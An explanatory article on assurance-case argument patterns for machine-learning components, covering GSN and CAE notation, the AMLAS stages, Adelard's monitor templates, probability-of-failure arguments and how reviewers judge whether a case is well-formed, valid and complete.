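# Assurance-case patterns for machine learning, and the tests of whether an argument is well-formed, valid and complete

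## What is an assurance case, and what is an argument pattern?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property is often safety, and engineers then call the argument a safety case, but it can also be security or reliability. Developers write the case, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor uses it to decide whether a system such as a reactor, aircraft or infusion pump may go into service. An argument pattern is a reusable outline for such a case, with blanks for the facts of a particular system.

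An often-quoted British defence standard requires the argument and evidence to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" in showing that people can safely use the system for a particular purpose and in particular surroundings. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim about the system, evidence about its design and tested behaviour, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The written argument is new, because conventional standards list the evidence a developer has to produce without giving the reasons the standard's committee had for thinking it sufficient.

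The three adjectives are hard to apply. Nobody can test every path through even a medium-sized program, so an assurance case is never a proof. It offers strong grounds for its conclusion, but Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted method for judging how strong they are. Reviewers can still ask narrower questions: whether the argument follows the rules of its notation (well-formed), whether the conclusion of each step follows from its premises (valid, in a stricter sense than the defence standard's), and whether anything is missing (complete).

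Industries adopted safety cases largely in response to accidents. Britain's nuclear industry began writing them for its reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that offshore operators also be required to write safety cases. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade, though this figure doesn't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. Developers of airliner software, by contrast, still work mainly from a guideline, DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Since 2011 it has named the assurance case as one way to justify an alternative method. Whether safety cases are worth their cost is an open question. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reports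 little systematic research on it and calls the evidence base poor.

### An argument as a tree

Early safety cases were prose, and a reader could need several passes to find the argument in them. That is one reason the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, recommends diagrams in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). Engineers mostly use either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the early 1990s, or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard developed. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules of GSN.

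Our example is a camera-based pedestrian detector, a neural network that processes video from behind a car's windscreen and marks the people in it so that the emergency brake can act. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020) gives a serious treatment of this kind of component. The tree that follows is a toy example with invented numbers.

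The top element is a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim: "The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe to operate within the emergency braking system." A goal has to be a full sentence that can be true or false. Two contexts beside it specify what the sentence is about. One refers to the detector's design description, and the other sets the operating conditions: city streets, daylight, dry weather or light rain, and speeds up to 50 km/h.

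The strategy below the top goal is a short note on the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. Here it reads "Argument over each hazard to which the detector may contribute". It has an assumption attached, "All such hazards are on the hazard list", and a justification, "The manufacturer's safety process works hazard by hazard". The two look alike on the page, but an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and everything beneath the strategy depends on it. A justification only explains why the author chose this approach, and it applies only to the element it is attached to.

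The strategy has two more goals under it. One is the claim that the team has acceptably managed the detector's part in the hazard "car fails to brake for a pedestrian"; the other is the same claim for "car brakes hard when nobody is there". The missed-pedestrian goal has a more specific goal under it, "The detector finds at least 99.5% of pedestrians within 40 metres". That goal is supported by a solution, GSN's name for a reference to an item of evidence. Here the evidence is the report of a test on 30,000 images not used in training. A solution is not itself a claim, so its author must state in the goal above it what the report is supposed to establish. The false-braking goal has nothing under it yet, so its author marks it with a small hollow diamond, meaning undeveloped.

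Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. SCSC reads the solid arrows from a goal to its subgoals as a single assertion that the subgoals, if all true, are sufficient to establish the goal. SCSC also points out that drawing the arrows does not make the assertion correct. In the toy tree, the step from "99.5% of pedestrians" to "acceptably managed" is doubtful because the 0.5% that the detector misses could be the same people in frame after frame.

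Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* has three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument describes how the author intends to support the claim, and evidence is a reference to a report or other document. The argument element is optional where the approach is obvious. Assurance 2.0, a more demanding framework, uses the same three elements and adds side claims, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as extra justification or assumptions that support an argument.

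| GSN element | Symbol | In the pedestrian tree | Nearest equivalent in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The detector is acceptably safe | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over each hazard | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | Test report | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Design description; operating conditions | Explanatory text within the claim |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | The hazard list leaves nothing out | Side claim |
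| Justification | Oval with a J | The process works hazard by hazard | Text of the argument, or a side claim |
| Undeveloped mark | Hollow diamond | False-braking goal | None of its own; a claim with nothing beneath it |

Rushby considers GSN and CAE similar. Their arrows point in opposite directions, and CAE authors tend to write more in the argument element, while GSN authors rely on the structure to convey the main argument. He also thinks both notations define some elements too loosely, such as context in GSN.

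The value of a top claim depends on its context. The claim covers only the system's operating conditions, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work (standards for automated driving call them the operational design domain). *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The top goal of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and one of the contexts attached to that goal is that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator. The goal is therefore about a simulation, although without that context it would seem to be about a car on a road. An author can also narrow the operating conditions until the claim is easy to defend but useless, as in SCSC's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

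### Reasons for doubt

A tree of goals records only the reasons in favour of its claims. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be wind shear or turbulence higher up.

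*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a daylight test drive on which the pedestrian detector missed whole groups of pedestrians within 40 metres. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust evidence, such as the discovery that half of the 30,000 test images come from the same drives as the training images. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, without disputing either one directly. For example, if the detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians but nearly all the people it misses are wheelchair users, the figure is correct, but it does not follow that the team has managed the hazard.

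SCSC warns that reviewers can easily attack good evidence when the fault lies in how the author used it. In GSN, a reviewer draws a challenge as a dashed arrow from a goal or an item of counter-evidence to the element or link in doubt, and puts a cross through whatever the challenge defeats. Challenges can themselves be challenged.

The team then gathers evidence. If the evidence refutes the defeater, the team removes it from the assessment. If not, the team may knowingly accept it as a residual doubt, for instance that the detector will sometimes miss a person lying flat behind a parked car. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete, and its top claim as unsupported, until the team has refuted or accepted every defeater.

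### From one argument to a pattern

The argument tree for pedestrian detection covers one detector in one braking system, but much of it would also work for a lane-keeping camera or a fuel pump. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly at York proposed that safety engineers write down successful arguments in a general form and reuse them, as programmers reuse design patterns. Design patterns were themselves based on an idea from the architect Christopher Alexander.

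A pattern in GSN is an ordinary tree with extra notation. Placeholders in brackets, such as {system Z}, stand for facts to be filled in later, and a small triangle marks each element that still needs them. A solid ball on a link means that the branch below it repeats, for instance once per hazard, and a label can give the number. A hollow ball means that the branch is optional. For example, a braking system that works only by day doesn't need a branch about night vision. A solid diamond marks a choice between alternatives. If track tests, road data or simulation could support a detection rate, the label "2 of 3" beside the diamond would require any two of them. Filling in these details for a particular system is called instantiation, and the finished argument should have no placeholders, balls or choices left.

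SCSC works through a pattern for software in general. Its top goal is "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}". Contexts refer to descriptions of the software, the system and the system's operating context, and there is an assumption that all system hazards have been correctly identified. The next goal is that the software's contribution to the system's hazards is acceptable, and the strategy beneath it takes each hazard in turn. A ball on the link from this strategy means that the branch is repeated for every hazard {X}. Each branch has a goal that the team acceptably manages the software's contribution to {X}, and a second ball means that the level below is repeated for every contribution {W}. Alongside the goals for these contributions is a goal that the ways in which the software may contribute to the hazard "are completely and correctly identified".

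SCSC instantiates the pattern by replacing Y with Fuel Control software and Z with the Engine System. The software can contribute to two hazards: fuel starvation, through its management of fuel distribution, the pump and the cut-off valve, and fuel exhaustion, through its monitoring of the fuel and its management of fuel jettison. The pattern's single hazard goal therefore becomes two in the argument, and its single contribution goal becomes five. The pedestrian tree is roughly the same pattern with the detector as Y, the emergency braking system as Z, and the level of separate contributions removed.

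In the engine example, one of the finished goals still refers to "Fuel Control software Y". This leftover placeholder in the standard's own demonstration suggests how easily people make mistakes when they fill in patterns by hand. The assumption about hazards is copied word for word into the engine argument. Because it has no blank, filling in the pattern doesn't prompt anyone to check whether it is true of this engine, so an author can fill in every blank correctly and still rely on an unexamined assumption.

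Partly for this reason, SCSC wants every pattern to have a written description as well as a diagram. The description should cover, among other things, when the pattern applies and what work remains after applying it. Rushby contrasts patterns with the building blocks that CAE offers for single argument steps. An author can state exactly which extra conditions make a single step valid. This is much harder for a whole outline, so the guidance for GSN patterns consists of critical questions for the user to consider.

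The terminology is not settled. Yu and colleagues call placeholders "hot spots". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use "pattern" for a modular fragment and "template" for the blueprint of a whole case, whereas SCSC uses "template" for a pattern that has no undeveloped goals and comes with a table of data to fill it. Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, report that Denney and Pai define a pattern mathematically as a directed hypergraph. This is a set of nodes in which each link runs from one parent to a group of children, because subgoals support their parent jointly. Labels on the nodes record their type, text and placeholders, and labels on the links record how often a branch may repeat and how many alternatives the author must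 choose.

Odu and colleagues collected 92 studies of assurance case patterns from two decades. However, Habli and colleagues say that engineers have reported very little reuse of patterns, particularly between organisations, which they attribute mainly to how few people publish their experience. Companies may reuse patterns without reporting it, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

### What changes when a component learns from data

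The behaviour of a machine-learning component comes from data, not from rules written by a programmer. Developers choose a model and a set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the examples well enough. This makes the method harder to apply at the lower end of the tree. For the fuel software, developers can write a requirement, such as when the cut-off valve must close, then test the program against it and trace it to lines of code. Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for a pedestrian detector, because no one knows how to define a person in terms of pixel values, which is why the developers used machine learning. A collection of labelled images serves as part of the specification instead. Whether the component meets its specification then depends partly on whether those images fairly represent the streets where the car will drive.

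Lee and colleagues describe a wider break with the older practice. They argue that classical safety cases assume that a system behaves predictably and that analysts have covered its hazards, whereas developers of modern AI discover what a model can do only after training it. Their main concern is generative and general-purpose models. Some of the difficulties they list, such as an outside supplier changing the model without notice or the lack of an agreed right answer to test against, matter less for a pedestrian detector. A manufacturer can freeze the network, and a human labeller can usually tell whether a picture contains a person.

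The upper part of SCSC's pattern still works for the detector, since one can go through the hazards one by one as before. But a branch of the fuel-control argument could end in a requirement and its test results. Because the detector lacks a specification, its branch needs further claims about the data, the training and the testing. Patterns for machine-learning components, including those of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), are attempts to write this lower part of the argument.

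## What do the patterns for machine-learning components argue?

AMLAS, from the University of York, divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages and provides a GSN pattern for each. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains the patterns claim by claim. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises them and works one example through all six stages. Both versions are mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and for models that stop learning before release. Developers fill in the patterns while they build the component, and they often have to return to earlier stages. After a failed test in stage five, for example, they may need to collect more data in stage three or rewrite a requirement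 in stage two.

The 2025 patterns make these claims:

| Stage | Main claim | Subclaims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | The main claims of stages 2 and 6 | None of its own |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model, as developed, satisfies those requirements | The requirements written for the model are a valid translation of the component's requirements; the model meets them for performance and robustness | Results of expert review or simulation; stage 5 |
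| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient | The data requirements make an adequate model possible; the data meets them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Justification report; validation results for each property |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model meets its requirements on internal test data; the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate | Internal test results; development log |
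| 5. Verification | The model satisfies a given requirement (repeated for each requirement) | Verification was independent of development; tests, mathematical proof or both show that the requirement holds | Test results; proofs; justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | The deployed component satisfies the requirements allocated to it | Changes of hardware or software do no harm; integration tests pass and are sufficient; a through-life process deals with broken assumptions | Validation report; test plan and results; log of assumptions |

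The six patterns form a branching argument. Stages 2 and 6 support stage 1, and stage 5 supports stage 2, so the direct case for the model rests on verification. The data and learning patterns attach to the side at assurance claim points, which GSN draws as small black squares to mark where the reader needs a further reason for confidence. This arrangement makes sense because good data can't guarantee a good model. Hawkins and colleagues claim only that the data is good enough to make an adequate model possible.

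### From a hazard to a number

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. They begin with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They derive how often the detector must succeed in a single frame from the number of signs on the roads, the number of frames in which each sign appears, and the way the decision software combines frames. They derive the distance at which it must detect signs from the car's top speed and worst-case braking. They don't show the arithmetic, but they arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

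The limit on false reports is weak on its own. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met it would report a phantom sign every three or four seconds. The requirement is acceptable only if the decision software ignores isolated detections, which is why the scoping pattern includes the system's architecture in the context of the claim. Like SCSC's software pattern, it also assumes that the earlier hazard work is correct, in this case that the system's safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument for this to the safety case of the whole vehicle.

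Stage two turns these requirements into measurable requirements for the model. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit the objects. The score must be at least 0.90, including at set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

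One score now represents three safety requirements, although Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. A detector could make up for poor positioning by rarely missing a sign. Paterson and colleagues recognise that using one score needs justifying, and propose to show that any box too inaccurate for the score is also too inaccurate for the 1.2-metre requirement. The argument needs the converse, that every breach of the 1.2-metre requirement produces a failing score, because the team will test the score.

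### Data and learning

The data pattern has a claim for each of four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data resembles the inputs the component will receive in use, and complete data covers the listed variations in operating conditions. Accuracy is mostly about labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite work by Krause and colleagues on retinal images, in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. Balance concerns the number of samples of each kind, and counting the samples in each class may not reveal a problem. For example, Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male.

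In the stop-sign example, the team has images from Germany for a car meant for British roads, so it removes the signs that Britain doesn't use. The images also come from a different camera from the one on the car, and the team argues that the two cameras are comparable. The data set must contain equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, but signs warning of particular animals are scarce, so the team merges them into a single class. That balances the classes without meeting the requirement as written. Completeness is harder because the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage give up to 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the data set must include samples of every viable one. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones, which raises the question of whether synthetic rain is enough like real rain.

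Stage four has the weakest evidence. The claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate all rest on the developers' own log. A log can show that someone thought about a choice, such as starting from a network trained for a self-driving truck, but it is weak evidence that the choice was right. The internal test results are stronger evidence, and they also let the team choose among several passing models according to how each trades missed signs against false detections.

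### Verification and deployment

The developers must not see the verification data, because they could then tune the model to those images. Unlike the development data, it need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want it gathered "using an adversarial mindset", with extra images of realistic but difficult cases, such as fog combined with low light and an obscured sign. Passing such a test is impressive, but its error rate does not estimate the error rate on the road, because the mix of images is deliberately unrepresentative.

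A team that uses mathematical proof has to show that the property it proved is relevant to safety. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a guarantee against pixel changes smaller than 0.06 is little evidence of how a network will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which models fog itself as a disturbance of adjustable strength. In their illustrative graph, the detector meets its requirement up to a strength of 0.5. The proof covers only the images in the verification set, and someone still has to argue that a strength of 0.5 represents thicker fog than the car will normally meet.

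The deployment pattern deals with differences between the laboratory and the car. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The 2021 version of AMLAS had separate claims that the system monitors for predicted errors of the model and responds to them acceptably, supported by a log of erroneous behaviour. The 2025 version has a single claim about through-life assurance, which covers broken assumptions. The accompanying text still calls for recovery mechanisms, but an author who only fills in the diagram is now less likely to be prompted for them. The same text supports monitoring after release with the example of a prostate cancer tool. When a hospital put the tool into use, a hazard emerged that the designers had not identified, in which the cancer finding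 was correct but the tissue map was incompletely marked, and the team had to redo part of the hazard analysis.

Several groups have applied AMLAS, which shows that teams can fill in the patterns. Festor and colleagues used it for a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, though that system learns by reinforcement and not from labelled examples. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and Richard Hawkins and others took a wildfire alert system through all the stages. These applications don't show whether the resulting safety cases are better than those written another way, and Paterson and colleagues describe their own evaluation as still under way. They also list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

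### Adelard's templates: a monitor, and the future

Adelard wrote its templates for the British government's defence laboratory, with a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) start from the claim that the whole system is acceptably safe, which is wider than the starting claim in AMLAS. They replace this with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour. The templates therefore include an argument for what AMLAS assumes about requirements, with separate branches for whether the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid (here meaning that meeting them would reduce the risk to an acceptable level). A further template covers the hazard analysis behind the requirements.

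The templates include a safety monitor because Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that a learned sensor would be good enough alone. In 2021 they thought it plausible to claim, for example, that a tracker would identify 80% of the pedestrians visible for at least a second. The monitor is simpler software that watches the sensor with three guards. The environment guard checks for conditions the sensor can't handle, the health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the model, and the behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs break set limits. If a guard detects a problem, a recovery function takes over, for example by slowing the vehicle to a stop. The argument makes separate claims about the sensor, the guards and recovery, plus a side claim that together they deliver the required property. The side claim is the hardest to support, and it fails if, for instance, the sensor and its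 guard depend on the same camera feed.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer guards without machine learning, since the guards need more assurance than the sensor does. But simple rules struggle to detect subtle changes in the environment, so they suggest, among other options, a network trained to report its own confidence. If P is the network's prediction, T the correct answer and c its confidence between 0 and 1, training scores the blend cP + (1 − c)T. Low confidence moves the blend towards the correct answer, and a penalty on low values of c keeps the network from reporting low confidence everywhere. The resulting c is not a probability, so the team has to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes. The guards would also miss some errors, because a wrong output can lie well within the permitted limits. For example, the detector might place a pedestrian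 on the pavement when she has stepped off it.

Another option is to compare several sensors. If five independent sensors each have precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote among them reaches 0.991. This figure depends on the sensors being independent, and if none of the training sets contained a particular kind of object, all five may miss it together.

AMLAS has a single claim about the system's future, whereas Adelard provides a template. The template's claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that an organisation exists that can handle further change. These claims cover issues that an argument about a component can easily miss, such as vehicles with old and new versions of a model sharing the road.

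The authors present their templates as scaffolding for the user's own thinking, unlike the template for a will, where someone has already done the thinking and the user supplies names. They encourage users to draw defeaters into the diagram, and one of their own finished examples still contains a doubt about re-verifying a changed model. Many of the defeaters came from two workshops with defence officials and outside experts. The authors say the templates were well received, but they had not yet filled them in for a specific vehicle, which would be a much harder test than a workshop.

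### Arguing from a probability of failure

AMLAS allows numerical requirements but has no method for estimating how often a model will fail in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds its templates around such an estimate. It starts from Adelard's top claim and reuses Adelard's requirements argument, then breaks the quantitative requirements down with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the probability of an accident from the fault probabilities, or start from a tolerable accident probability and work out how often the classifier may be wrong.

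The classifier's share is its probability of misclassification per random input, written λ. "Random" means drawn according to the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into m small cells and compute

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. Suppose, as a toy example with three conditions in place of many tiny cells, that 90% of images are clear, 9% rainy and 1% foggy, and that the detector errs on 0.1%, 1% and 20% of them respectively. Then λ is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.002, or 0.38%. Fog accounts for more than half of the total. A plain average of the three error rates would give 7%, which describes a road where it is foggy a third of the time.

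In the real method, each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The method estimates Opᵢ by smoothing the distribution of the collected data and λᵢ by trying random inputs within the cell. Images have far too many cells for this, so the method first compresses the data, then estimates the profile in the compressed form and tests only a sample of cells.

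The method depends on seven stated assumptions, and two are especially doubtful. One is that the data set represents the operational profile. Developers often collect balanced data on purpose, as the stop-sign team did, and Dong and colleagues agree that such data would need reweighting first. The other concerns cells that contain no data, where nobody knows the correct label. The method treats the label that the model predicts most often there as correct, so a model that is consistently wrong in such a cell counts as right. Dong and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions, which are the ones a safety engineer most wants to find.

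Their experiments show how much this could matter. On a simple two-dimensional data set with 62,500 cells, the classifier got 1.8% of test points wrong, but the estimate of λ was 0.49%. They attribute the gap to the model's robustness. The way they label empty cells could also have lowered the estimate, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. They also report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper 97.5% confidence bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but their own formula uses the square root of the variance, which would put the bound near 0.9%. The printed bound fits only if the figures they label as variances are really standard deviations.

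They also tried the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other structures. A systematic hazard study produced a fault tree in which misclassifying an object can lead to the vehicle coming too close to an asset. They proposed human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for acceptable risk, but noted that there is little data on how well either performs, so the tree had no agreed top-level risk figure to divide among components. For a physical ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, they retrained the detector on images altered to fool it, which is meant to make a model more robust. Its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and they concluded that such training can make a model less reliable overall. The templates cover only classification and leave the claims about position, timing and tracking undeveloped.

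### How much should the top claim cover?

All three sets of patterns turn the claim about safety into a claim that requirements are met, so the argument is only as good as the hazard analysis that produced those requirements. The patterns differ in how much the top claim covers. AMLAS has the narrowest claim, that one component meets the requirements allocated to it. This is easier to support but less useful to a regulator, who has to decide about a whole car. Paterson and colleagues accept this and say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system, such as York's own method for autonomous systems in complex environments or the automotive standard ISO 21448. Adelard's patterns and those of Dong and colleagues claim safety for the whole system, but both leave large parts of the argument undeveloped, including the role of human operators in Adelard's.

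In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York widened the claim further with the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), a safety case for a whole AI system in its social setting. It treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and is meant to cover general-purpose models as well as narrow components. AMLAS provides the part of the argument about the component. Habli and colleagues illustrate the argument with examples. The wider claim is closer to what the public wants to know, but it is harder to find decisive evidence for. No test can settle whether a loss of privacy is worth a gain in safety in the way that a test can show that a detector misses too many stop signs.

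SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, and an instruction to such a model can itself start a hazard, as when a passenger tells the car to overtake and there is no room. The robustness requirements in AMLAS's example vary rain and glare, which have a handful of levels each. Nobody can list the ways of phrasing an unsafe request so easily, and Paterson and colleagues say that their method is not primarily for large language models. Yu and colleagues wrote their patterns for driving models of this kind, but the SimLingo safety case covers only a simulator, so the patterns have not yet been tested with evidence from real roads.

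Lee and colleagues, also writing in 2026, offer a catalogue of kinds of claim, argument and evidence, without a fixed top claim, from which an author assembles a template for the system at hand. This flexibility suits generative AI, where two products built on the same model may need quite different cases. It also makes the catalogue less useful to a novice than a fixed pattern, because an author has to know already which questions matter. An author who follows AMLAS has to address the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, even if she would not have thought of them herself.

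## What do "well-formed", "valid" and "complete" mean, and who defines them?

No standard appears to define all three words together. "Well-formed" and "valid" come from logic, while "complete" is mostly a safety engineering term for a list of hazards with nothing missing. Writers on assurance cases have combined the three in different ways. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, comes closest to using them all. In the scope clause of the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary, but possibly not sufficient, for an "acceptably well-formed and acceptably complete" safety case. The clause gives no test for either quality. UL also defines a valid argument, but its definition is very different from the one used in logic.

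### Four steps for reviewing a GSN argument

SCSC bases its review method for GSN arguments on four steps that Tim Kelly published in 2007: comprehension, well-formedness, expressive sufficiency, and criticism and defeat.

In the comprehension step, reviewers identify the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. This can take what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology" if the case is badly written prose. It should take little effort with a GSN diagram, where reviewers mainly check that the author has used each symbol for its proper purpose. For example, the strategy in the pedestrian tree is "Argument over each hazard to which the detector may contribute". If it instead read "The team has dealt with every hazard", it would be a claim, and GSN has no proper way to support a claim in a strategy box.

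Reviewers then check for well-formedness by looking for structural faults such as circular arguments, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role, and disconnected fragments. In the pedestrian tree they would find the false-braking goal, which has no support yet. This is normal in a draft but would be a fault in the final version. Software can do some of this checking because it takes no knowledge of cars. GSN's rules already forbid a goal from supporting itself, so the comprehension and well-formedness steps both partly test whether the author followed the notation.

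An argument is expressively sufficient if its author has written enough for a reader to follow it. The goal "The detector finds at least 99.5% of pedestrians within 40 metres" doesn't specify whether a pedestrian counts as found after one frame or only if the detector marks her in every frame. A reviewer should ask for that definition before criticising the number. SCSC lists words that are essentially meaningless until the author defines them, including "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely". The AMLAS claim that the type of model is appropriate therefore needs a context that defines "appropriate".

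In the criticism step, reviewers ask whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC suggests six things to consider:

- coverage, which is poor if a conclusion about all hazards rests on evidence about some of them
- dependency, which weakens two pieces of evidence that share one flawed model of the system
- definition, meaning whether the author has made the claim too narrow or too broad
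- directness, since evidence about the development process says little about the finished product
- relevance, which is doubtful if the test report is for an earlier version of the software
- robustness, meaning how easily a change in the evidence would upset the conclusion

These don't combine into a score. For example, a detector that passes by a wide margin usually gives more assurance than one that barely passes, but SCSC notes that a narrow pass in a pessimistic analysis may be more persuasive than an easy pass in an optimistic one.

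SCSC's diagram of the method ends there, but its text adds a fifth step, in which reviewers audit the evidence. If the case contains the claim that the team has closed every hazard in the hazard log, someone has to check the log. Reviewers should also look for facts that the author left out. SCSC describes this as one of the hardest parts of the work, because noticing an omission takes deep knowledge of the field.

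Kelly calls none of the steps a test of validity or completeness. The criticism step includes something like a validity test, but reviewers check whether the support for a conclusion is "strong enough", not whether it guarantees the conclusion. Reviewers check completeness in two steps, looking for unsupported claims in the well-formedness step and for gaps in coverage in the criticism step.

### Two meanings of "valid"

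SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* takes its definition of validity from formal logic. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity is a property of the inference, so an argument with false premises can be valid. SCSC accepts that a case under development may contain arguments that are "valid but unsupported", and such a case is not yet sound.

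*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives UL's definition, under which an argument is valid if evidence supports all its claims and that evidence is itself valid, meaning that it rests on factual, objective data. This is much closer to a logician's idea of good premises than to logical validity.

An argument can be valid by one of these definitions and invalid by the other. Suppose an author claims that the pedestrian detector finds at least 99.5% of pedestrians by day and by night. The only subclaim is that it finds at least 99.5% by day, supported by a factual report of a daytime test. The argument is valid by UL's definition, because every claim has evidence beneath it and the evidence is factual. It is not logically valid, because the detector could do well by day and badly at night. Suppose the author then adds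 the subclaim "The detector does at least as well at night as by day", with nothing to support it. The argument is now logically valid, because the two subclaims together guarantee the conclusion, but it is no longer valid by UL's definition, because one claim has no evidence. Neither version includes evidence that the detector works well at night.

An assessor could object that a daytime test doesn't support a claim about the night, and so reject the original version under UL's definition too. That reading is sensible, but it leaves the logical test implicit in the word "supports", so an assessor may forget to apply it.

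The definitions also differ on whether validity can change over time. Logical validity depends only on how the claims are related, so an argument can't lose it. Herd and Heinemann treat validity as something an argument can lose, for instance when the data a component meets in use drifts away from its training data. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at construction sites, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, or 95.66%. In simulation, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the detector misses in each frame. If that share exceeds a threshold, their method immediately lowers confidence in the claim. A logician would say the argument is as valid as before, but one of its premises now looks false.

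Many writers use "valid" more loosely still. The British defence wording applies it to a whole safety case, and ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats that wording as guidance for military projects. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also assesses offshore safety cases for validity, and Chowdhury's *Assurance Case Templates* (2021) reports that the regulator uses 36 principles to do so, covering matters such as emergency response and dismantling the installation. In this usage "valid" means roughly "good enough to accept". It is clearer to keep "valid" for the logician's meaning and to call a claim with good evidence "supported".

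### Should the steps be deductive?

SCSC defines validity but leaves it out of the GSN review because it regards assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. In its example, a driver travelling at 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit, until one learns that the road is private. In theory a reviewer can always find an exception like this, so SCSC advises reviewers to use judgement and not pursue "an unattainable deductive argument". This inductive view is somewhat at odds with SCSC's own reading of the arrows in a GSN diagram, which treats true subgoals as enough to make the goal true.

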